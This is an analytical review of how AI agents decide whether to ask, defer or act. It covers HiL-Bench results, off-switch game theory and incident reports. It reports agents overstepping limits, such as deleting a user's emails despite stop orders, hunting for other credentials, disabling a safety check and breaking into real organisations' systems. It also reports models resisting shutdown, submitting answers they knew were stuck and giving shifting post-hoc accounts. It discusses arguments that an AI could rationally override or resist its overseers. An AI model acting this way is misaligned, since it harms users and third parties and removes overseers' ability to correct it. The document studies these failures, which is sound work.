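| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Every model could do most of the tasks when it had all the information, but none passed 40% when it had to decide what to ask. The GPT models asked fairly good questions, more than half of which addressed a blocker, but they asked very few. GPT-5.3 Codex averaged one question per SQL task, and those tasks contain about four blockers each.

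An agent must resolve every blocker to pass a task, so moderate recall leads to a low pass rate. If an agent resolves each of four blockers with a probability of 61%, independently of the others, it resolves all four in 14% of attempts (0.61⁴), and in at least one of three attempts on 36% of tasks. Claude passed 39% of the SQL tasks, close to this estimate, so unasked questions can explain nearly all of its failures there. The same calculation gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4, which passed 17%, probably because its questions were concentrated on a few tasks.

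All four models passed far fewer software tasks than SQL tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that general engineering practice nearly always offers a plausible default in software, so missing information is easy to overlook. SQL tasks more often depend on a company's private definitions, which are harder to guess without noticing the gap.

### Unnoticed gaps and ignored doubts

The researchers also used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by what went wrong. Among the GPT models' reasoning failures on SQL tasks, between 76% and 89% came from applying a wrong belief. Letting the models ask a human hardly changed this pattern, because they rarely detected that information was missing.

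The researchers call a run an alignment failure when the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up to finish the task. GPT-5.4, for example, had to find mentorship badges but silently dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Claude Opus 4.6 more often saw the problem and carried on. In 45% of its alignment failures on SQL tasks, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

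The 45% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only 20 failed runs, in which Claude had no way to ask a question, although it could still have reported that the task was impossible as written. When Claude could ask, the share was 40%, again out of 20. Under that same condition, the share was 35% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 31% for Gemini, so Claude is not the only model that submits against the evidence.

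Better calibration would not fix this second pattern. An agent that recognizes it is stuck already has a low success estimate, and a more accurate estimate would still be low. The agent lacks a rule or habit of asking a question when its estimate is low. Calibration could do more for an agent that overlooks missing information, since it might learn that certain kinds of tasks often fail even when they look simple. It would then have a reason to ask, but it still couldn't tell what to ask about.

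Other studies have found the same gap between recognising a problem and acting on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 had several possible readings, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When the prompt asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the prompt asked for an answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

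These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first figure overstates how well they recognised ambiguity, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. But that cannot explain a drop from well over half to one in twenty.

The evidence on agents comes from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests them on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair are the same except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree. In some pairs, the agent can discover the problem only by using its tools. In 74% of the cases where agents failed to stop on these tasks, they had already received the decisive information from a tool. In one run, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content.

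The 74% includes agents that received the information but did not understand what it meant for the task, as well as agents that saw the problem and ignored it. More information would not have helped either group, because they already had what they needed.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to ask questions. They trained Qwen3 32B, a medium-sized open model, by reinforcement learning on 120 tasks of one type and tested it on 30 others. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also received a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had found.

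On a task with five blockers, finding four with four questions scores 4 × 0.3 + 0.8, or 2 points. Finding the same four with 50 questions scores 2 − 4.6, or −2.6, which is below the 0 for asking nothing. A question that hits a new blocker is worth 0.5 points in total, so asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of a hit is above one in six. That cutoff is the same for a harmless query and for a command that deletes customer data.

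After training, precision and recall improved on tasks of the same type. The pass rate also improved, even though the reward did not depend on whether the finished work was correct. A model trained only on SQL tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, but these gains were smaller.

The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, and did not just pick up habits specific to SQL or software. They may be right, and the better precision shows that the model didn't simply ask more questions. But both task types used the same question tool and every task had three to five blockers, so a model that had learned to expect several gaps and ask narrow questions about them would transfer just as well. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the model on tasks with nothing missing.

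Training can teach a model when to ask and when not to, at least in a narrow setting. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out which object a user meant. The untrained model was right 78% of the time, slightly less often than a version that never asked, and most of its questions were offers of further help. A trained version asked in every ambiguous conversation and in none of the clear ones. An agent working in a large codebase has a much harder job, because it first has to find out what could be unclear.

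### Telling commercial agents to ask

Most companies cannot retrain a model, but they can change its harness, the software around it that supplies its instructions, tools and permissions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several commercial harnesses. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7% of the tasks, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3%. In the original test's simpler research harness, the same two models had passed 29% and 27%. Some commercial harnesses strongly discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had started coding, which helps explain their agents' low pass rates.

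The researchers then added a new question tool and detailed instructions on when and how to ask. In the strongest version, they told the agent that it would fail if it did not ask, and forbade it to infer answers from the existing code. Codex's pass rate rose to 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code's pass rate reached only 12% with this wording and 15% with the best instructions the researchers found. Its average number of questions rose by only about one.

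Claude Code improved more after the removal of a clause that let it skip a question if it thought the answer was in the codebase. Removing the clause did not help Codex. An instruction that works for one agent may therefore do little for another, so a company that changes agents has to test its instructions again.

A one-sentence warning that it would fail without asking improved Codex a lot, but the warning was true of every task in the test. Nobody checked how often it makes Codex interrupt people when nothing is missing. Like the small models that Moon tested, Codex may be responding to the wording of its instructions rather than to how much it needs an answer.

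### Newer models, and tasks that need no question

Scores on HiL-Bench have risen quickly. By early December 2026, the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at about 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%. It apparently counts a task as passed if one of three attempts succeeds. The gap of early 2026 therefore no longer describes the best agents well. But better models don't explain all of the rise, because the unchanged Claude Opus 4.6 went from 24% in the original results to 38% on the leaderboard. Two thirds of the tasks are also public, so developers could have trained their models on them.

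A separate test with recent models shows a smaller but still substantial gap. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client first and then wrote the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best and completed 67% of the jobs. The researchers ran two cheaper models under three conditions:

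| Model | No questions allowed | Could ask the client | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between the outer columns for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The prompt had told the agents to clarify critical details, so they didn't have to work out for themselves that they needed to ask.

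HiL-Bench's main limitation is that every task requires the agent to ask for information. Real instructions also have gaps that an agent can fill by looking around, which *LHAW* (2026), another test, classes as benign. An agent that treated every gap as a blocker would do well on HiL-Bench but wear out the engineer with unnecessary questions. Tests that include tasks with no missing information expose this problem, and models do worse on them than one might expect from a high HiL-Bench score.

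Liu and colleagues' paired tasks are one such test. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it goes ahead with the sound task and stops on the flawed one, so always acting and always stopping both score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models handled 81% of the sound tasks correctly and 59% of the flawed ones. They were no more likely to stop on tasks that would change something, such as sending money or deleting a file, than on tasks that only called for a report. The cost rule requires more caution for tasks that change something, so this is a serious weakness.

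*Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a similar test written by lawyers in Singapore. It includes 760 legal questions with facts left out, each paired with a complete version. Without web search, 19 models asked nothing in about 39% of the incomplete cases and asked needless questions in about 28% of the complete ones. Making these models ask more or less often in every case would reduce one error and increase the other. They need to get better at distinguishing incomplete cases from complete ones, which is the same problem as low discrimination in success estimates.

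Agents are also poor at judging which facts matter. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four leading models planning jobs, such as routing vehicles, and withheld some of the day's facts. In one job, an early return time for the first vehicle changes the best route, but one for the second vehicle makes no difference. A program calculated the exact effect of each fact. By asking questions, the models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so their questions were almost indiscriminate. Between 58% and 98% of their first plans could not be carried out.

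### Late questions and incomplete answers

An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing a detail from tasks and supplying it at fixed points during the work. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the work succeeded 78% of the time, close to the 80% for agents that knew it from the start. Success fell to 50% when they learned it after 30% of the work, and after 70% they did no better than agents that never learned it. The benefit of supplying missing inputs, such as which data source to use, declined more slowly. Some of these groups were small, so the percentages are uncertain.

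When models could decide for themselves whether to ask questions on a set of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first 50% of the way through. If answers about the goal lose their value as quickly on office tasks as on other tasks, most of these questions came too late to settle what the user wanted.

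HiL-Bench found that agents discover most gaps only by exploring, but an agent can explore by reading before it changes anything. It can read the customer table and count the conflicting addresses before it starts writing the merge script, and it should ask about them then.

Real people also answer differently from simulated ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the person with the missing facts, in 79 sessions. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. HiL-Bench's simulated human is more forthcoming than real people, since it always gives the full answer to a question that it matches to a blocker. A real person asked which address to keep may say only "the newer one", and the agent then has to notice that some of the records have no dates. The simulated human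 is also stricter, because it returns nothing to a vague question that might prompt a helpful colleague to mention the problem. HiL-Bench scores could therefore be too high or too low for an agent working with real people.

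## Why an agent sure of its own judgement gains nothing from being corrected

Asking the engineer does no good if the agent ignores her answer. Suppose the agent proposes to merge the address columns and she tells it to stop. If the agent wants what is best for the company, it has a reason to stop, because her refusal is evidence that the merge would do harm. But if the agent is already certain that the merge is good, her answer can't change its mind, and it has no reason of its own to obey.

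Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out how strong this reason is. In their game, a robot has one action in mind, and a human can switch the robot off. Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, on a scale where doing nothing is worth 0. The human knows *U*. The robot wants *U* to be as high as possible but has only a belief about it. It has three choices:

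- Act at once, without the human's consent, which yields *U*.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Propose the action and let the human decide, which yields *U* if she allows it and 0 if she stops it.

The first choice covers both disabling the off switch and not asking, because the two have the same value in the game. In practice they are very different, because the engineer can still interrupt an agent that didn't ask.

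*U* also differs from success at the task. An agent may delete a column exactly as it expected to and still harm the company, if the company needed that column. An agent that overestimates its chance of success will usually overestimate *U* as well. But an agent that estimates its chance of success accurately can still be far too sure that the company wants the job done.

### What deferring is worth

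Suppose the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Deferring then yields *U* or 0, whichever is larger. Without her, the robot has to choose between acting and doing nothing on the basis of its average estimate, E[*U*]. The gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This is never negative, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least *U* and at least 0, so its average is at least E[*U*] and at least 0.

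If E[*U*] is positive, the robot would otherwise act, and the human improves the result only by stopping a harmful action. The gain is then

P(*U* < 0) × average loss when *U* is negative

A robot that is certain *U* is positive gains nothing from being corrected, because it sees no loss for a human to prevent. A robot that is certain *U* is negative also gains nothing, since it would have switched itself off anyway. The robot only needs to be certain of the sign of *U*, not its size. An agent may not know whether the merge will save the company ten dollars or ten thousand, but if it is sure the merge will save something, it gains nothing by asking.

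The agent should ask when the gain from deferring exceeds the loss from asking. The earlier threshold rule is the special case in which the action either succeeds or fails.

Now suppose the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with a positive mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The gain is

*σ* × φ(*μ*/*σ*) − *μ* × Φ(−*μ*/*σ*)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. The table applies this to three beliefs.

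| Belief about *U* | Estimated chance of harm | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 2 | 6.7% | 0.06 |

All three agents would ask if asking carried no penalty, but with a penalty of 0.1, only the first does. Suppose the first agent's belief is calibrated. Then the second agent has the right mean but too narrow a range, which is overprecision, and the third has an inflated mean, which is overestimation. Both skip a question that would have been worth 0.30 after subtracting the penalty.

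An inflated mean can do more damage than too narrow a range. Suppose the calibrated mean is −1 with a standard deviation of 2, so the merge is more likely to do harm than good. An overprecise agent with the right mean would do nothing and miss the same 0.30 gain from asking. An agent that puts the mean at 3 would run the merge and lose 1 on average, which is 1.30 worse than asking. Putting the mean at 1 does no harm here, because the agent is still unsure enough to ask and the engineer can stop the merge.

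A narrow range can be justified. An agent that has read the customer table and tested the script may have good reason for a standard deviation of 0.5, and then it is right not to give up 0.1 to ask a question. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

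### When the human makes mistakes

The same paper gives the example of a toddler alone in a self-driving car. Nobody would give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the robot's best choice for any belief about *U* and any pattern of human error. Let *r*₋ be the chance that the human stops a harmful action and *r*₊ the chance that she allows a good one. Deferring is better than acting when

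P(*U* < 0) × *r*₋ × average loss > P(*U* ≥ 0) × (1 − *r*₊) × average gain

The left side is the harm she prevents and the right side is the good she blocks. (The printed theorem contains a slip, and this version follows from its proof.)

Suppose the engineer is equally likely to make either mistake, and asking her has no drawbacks. The calibrated agent, listed first in the table, should defer to her as long as she is wrong less than 22% of the time. The limit is 0.4% for the overprecise agent and 1.9% for the agent with the inflated mean. If she is wrong 5% of the time, the calibrated agent will defer to her and both overconfident agents will go ahead without her. The limits would be higher if she made most of her mistakes on close calls, where they do little harm. But even a well-calibrated, uncertain agent should stop deferring to someone who is wrong often enough.

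Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a small chance of human error can be enough to make an agent better off not asking. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so he is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, Rob does better by not asking.

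Suppose the chance is 2% and Rob hears her answer anyway. A "no" lowers the probability that she would like the hotel from 90% to about 16%. If she would like it, the booking is worth 45 on average, and if not, it loses only 5. The expected gain from booking (16% of 45, or about 7) still exceeds the expected loss (84% of 5, or about 4), so Rob books the hotel against her instructions. As Neth points out, an agent can want to hear the answer without deferring to it.

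Rob's choice is sensible if his belief about Alice is well founded. If it isn't, he makes the same calculation and overrules her when she is right. The off-switch game was appealing because the robot would let itself be corrected, so designers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly in advance. Neth argues that once the human can err, designers have to get the robot's starting beliefs right instead, which is presumably as hard.

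Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reach a similar result for a robot that has to learn what the human wants. The human gives it a list of her preferences between pairs of options, some of them mistaken. The paper proves that if she can make mistakes, deferring is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty. If deferring carries a penalty, such a robot won't defer even to a human who is never wrong. The paper also reports a simulation of 1,000 games with 30 noisy preferences each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her preferences never deferred, while robots that also kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

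They compare the first robot to a neural network that gives no measure of uncertainty, and warn against building assistants that way. The warning applies only loosely to language models, which can at least state a probability when asked. They also model any failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which makes the result sound more alarming than it is for an agent that merely skips a question.

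### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

The engineer may know which address the company wants to keep but not that the script has a bug. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that missing information can justify acting without asking even if the human never makes an error of judgement. In their example, an agent has code that deletes some files for a user. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows whether the code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and they have these values:

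| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user has to decide without knowing whether the code is old or new. Her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code can do little damage, and asking about it would lead the user to block it on version 1.0, where it works.

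The obvious remedy is for the agent to tell the human what it has found. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can pass on everything it observed, the human can make every decision with no loss of value. But if it can send only a limited message, such as a one-line summary, the best policy can involve less deference to the human than if it could send nothing. The proofs assume that the agent interprets its observations correctly. An overconfident agent might misjudge which version the code suits and run it for what looks like the same good reason.

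*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a robot that learns people's preferences will shut down when it should. Two of them are that the robot knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. An engineer who is allowed to halt a job merely because she feels uneasy will break the second condition.

### A wrong model of what people want

An agent can be uncertain about an action's value and still have no reason to listen to a human, if it is sure the action is better than the alternative. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game where an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign in the agent's model,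 so the agent believes the action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than the safe alternative.

The faulty agent doesn't know which of the two is correct, but both are higher than 1, so nothing the human tells it can change its choice. It ignores a shutdown command for the same reason. The error leads to a loss of 50 in only 5% of games, but that makes the average result negative whatever orders the human gives.

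Carey's remedy is to stop relying on the agent's judgement to decide whether it shuts down. In a version of the game where the agent is hard-coded to obey a shutdown command, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. This works only while the agent can't avoid situations where the command applies, and a faulty agent will avoid them if it can. Carey therefore proposes putting a small, separately verified shutdown module in an agent that has no incentive to remove it, but leaves open how to build such an agent.

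Requiring an agent to obey every order can lead to worse results. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that a robot that correctly infers people's preferences from their orders does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and does better whenever people sometimes give bad orders. It does better by disobeying some of those bad orders.

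Their result assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people might care about. A robot whose model left out some of these considerations became overconfident, disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Suppose the agent's model of the merge covers storage space and speed but not the company's legal duty to keep old addresses. The engineer's order to keep the column then looks like a mistake, because nothing in the model could explain it. Adding irrelevant considerations made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one. Designers who are unsure whether a consideration matters should therefore include it.

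Milli and colleagues also suggest a trial period. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed had that order been its first. With their method of estimating preferences, a robot with a good model should follow a first order almost every time. If the robot would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when the model was missing considerations and did no harm otherwise.

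Carey objects that a trial period would miss some errors. An agent might not distinguish between two actions, such as archiving a column and deleting it. If the engineer always archives, the agent predicts her choices perfectly, finishes the trial and starts deleting. Even so, the trial takes little effort and will catch many cruder errors. Milli and colleagues accept that models of people are still imperfect, and recommend that robots err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

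### An agent that has learned all it can

An agent becomes less uncertain as it learns, so if it defers to humans only because it is uncertain, it may eventually stop deferring. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the Berkeley research centre of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper.

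Suppose a powerful AI thinks that one of three goals is the right one, and has begun to pursue the first. It sees people moving to switch it off and concludes that the first goal is wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two is right. If it compromises between them, it will achieve, say, 40% of what is possible. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue the right goal themselves and achieve 60%. If it avoids being switched off and studies people until it knows the right goal, it will then achieve 90%. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain about the goal.

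In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*, but they had acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those and then decide. One way to prevent this would be to make the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people. Arbital argues that this would also remove the AI's reason to defer, because the AI defers only if it thinks people act on the right goal, and in that case it could learn about the goal by watching them.

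Defenders of the approach can reply that an AI that really had learned what people want would be right to carry on. Arbital accepts this, and says that if anyone knew how to specify starting beliefs that reliably led to the right goal, shutdown would no longer be the main problem. The danger is an AI that studies all the evidence and confidently reaches the wrong answer because its starting beliefs were wrong. The objection is therefore a more general version of Carey's, and the disagreement is mostly about whether people can specify good enough starting beliefs. This danger is most worrying for an AI much more capable than the people overseeing it. An agent merging two address columns has not learned everything relevant about the company, and if it acts as if it had, it is simply overconfident.

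Deference doesn't require uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a framework by Nayebi that ranks an agent's goals in strict order of priority and provably meets criteria for accepting correction, even if the agent is sure what people want.

### Whether language models work this way

These results don't explain why a current language model stops or carries on. The robot in the game assigns a probability to every possible value of *U* and picks the option with the highest average. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. There is no good evidence that these models compute anything like the gain from deferring.

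Models sometimes behave as the theory predicts. In an experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models playing software contractors accepted or declined jobs roughly in line with their own stated chances of success. But nobody told them to stop a job, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to correction.

Experiments on shutdown are closer to the game, and they show that the wording of instructions strongly affects whether models resist. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to comply reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind researchers eliminated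 the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down.

The off-switch game is consistent with this, since an instruction to comply is also information about what people want. But a model that had simply learned to follow clear instructions would behave the same way without estimating the value of anything. If an agent works like the robot in the game, more accurate estimates should make it more willing to accept correction where it used to be overconfident, but they may make no difference if it has only learned to follow instructions. A company that has improved its agent's estimates therefore still has to test whether the agent stops when told to.

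## Cases in which agents went ahead without asking

An agent that acts without asking may be sure of itself and wrong. It may also know that it is overstepping, have lost an instruction to wait, or have nobody to ask. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why a coding agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeager behaviour. The agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but does more than the user would approve, such as using a password it happened to find.
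- Honest mistakes about an action's reach. The agent thinks, for example, that a shared system is only a test copy.
- Planted instructions. Text in a file or web page redirects the agent from the user's task to an attacker's.
- Misaligned goals. The agent pursues an aim of its own.

Overconfidence explains honest mistakes best, since an agent that is too sure it is working on a test copy sees no need to ask. An overeager agent may have misjudged only what the user would allow, or may not have considered that at all.

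Anthropic keeps an internal log of such actions. In one case, a user typed "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It apparently considered the match good enough, although the name was its only evidence and the job could have belonged to someone else. The user had just typed the request, so the agent could have asked. Of the cases in the log, this one looks most like overconfidence, but it may not be, because a well-calibrated agent that cared too little about errors would have done the same.

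Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent was probably right that the command would work, but it misunderstood what the user wanted. Anthropic describes the case both as a misinterpreted instruction and as overeager behaviour, so its first two causes are not clearly separate.

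In two other cases, the agent had clear evidence of a barrier. One agent received an access-denied error and searched the system for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Another tried to release some software, failed a safety check, and tried again with the check switched off. The second agent may have been too sure that the check was wrong. But a more accurate estimate of success would not have stopped the first agent, since another credential may well work.

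Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate what its automatic check on agents' actions should block. They therefore can't show how common each cause is.

### Lost and incomplete instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her account. The arrangement had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary to save space. Yue believes her instruction was lost at that point. The agent started deleting emails, and she sent four messages in about three minutes, three of them telling it to stop. It continued until she ran to the computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue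 OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

Overconfidence doesn't explain this case. The agent apparently believed its job was to clear the inbox, and it may have judged correctly which emails were worthless. The agent could have asked, and Yue had already required it to, so it didn't need to estimate anything. More accurate estimates would not have restored the missing instruction. A very cautious agent might still have doubted that its summary was complete and checked before deleting emails in bulk.

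The lost instruction doesn't explain everything either, because Yue's orders to stop came after the deletions had begun. Her screenshot doesn't show whether the model had read those orders between commands.

Instructions can also have gaps from the start. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the details. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the police tip form and wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

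The instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not using forms. The model may have treated the form as practice material, although the page was about a real case. The test ran automatically, so there was probably nobody to ask. A success estimate would not have helped, because the model did what it set out to do.

### Evidence that the surroundings were real

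Four further incidents are more informative, because researchers replayed parts of three of them to find out what the models believed. In all four, a Claude model was given a security test in which it had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. No prompt specified which systems were part of the exercise, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

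Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed this to the models' belief that the targets were simulated. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised that explanation, admitting that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. The researchers had since changed the evidence in the records of the runs and let the models continue from there. This is a good test for overconfidence because if a mistaken belief caused an action, correcting the belief should prevent it.

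Overconfidence seems to explain only part of why Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. During the task, the model treated only 1% of the results it saw as signs of the real internet. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same results one at a time, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly but didn't do so during the task. When the researchers added stronger evidence just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A direct statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

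Even the model's own stated doubts should have stopped it. In one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. A 5% risk is enough reason to stop and ask if the harm would be more than 20 times as bad as the interruption, and an attack on an uninvolved company surely would be. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2%. Across all the replays in which it admitted some risk and faced this question, it switched to claiming certainty in 56% and stopped or scaled back in 7%. Its estimate of the risk was wrong, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and its threshold for acting was far too low, which Anthropic calls recklessness.

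Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions when the internet connection was deliberate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it did so in 9 of 43 runs by the UK's AI Security Institute.

An unreleased research model's actions depended more on whether it believed its environment was real. After its target machine shut down, the model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica. It then attacked unrelated systems until it recognised a real company's name and stopped. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that moment. It always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never stopped when they began it with a statement that everything was simulated.

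The model's mistaken belief seems to have come partly from a drive to finish the task. When it saw only clear evidence that the internet was real, it left the real systems alone but always looked for other targets that might be simulated. No human took part in the run. When the researchers added a command for ending the task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of losing its target. A working way to hand the task back might have prevented this incident even if the model's judgement had been no better.

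Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that it had permission because the company could be reached from the exercise and had almost the same name as the fictional one, the same kind of evidence as the similar job name. Further signs that the company was real hardly changed how often it acted against the target (69% of replays before, 67% after). A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. A note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 was overconfident about its authority, which an estimate of its chance of success would not measure.

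In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It was not overconfident about the task, which it recognised was now impossible. It tried to abort, then tried seven more times during the run, but the harness gave it no way to stop. In the meantime it broke into another organisation's system, which it wrongly described as part of the exercise.

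Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Anthropic found such actions in 82% of runs by Mythos 5, compared with 31% by Claude Opus 5 and 33% by Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to say how they would behave on a real network.

### What agents say afterwards

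An agent's later explanation does not show how confident it was beforehand. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This apparent confession of deliberate disobedience conflicts with her explanation that compaction had removed the instruction, although Tom's Hardware suggests that a vague version survived. The agent may also have read the instruction again in her question, or agreed with her because she was upset.

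In Anthropic's replays, such answers changed easily. In one replay, Opus 4.7 put the chance that it was authorised at 95%. The researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. Every time they asked, the model said that the authorisation did not cover this and that it should have stopped earlier. Someone who saw only the second answer might conclude that the model had known this all along. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note.

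To find out how sure an agent was, a company needs either a confidence estimate recorded before the agent acted or a replay of the case with different evidence, to see whether the action changes. The recorded estimate may be inaccurate, but the agent can't have adjusted it to fit the outcome.

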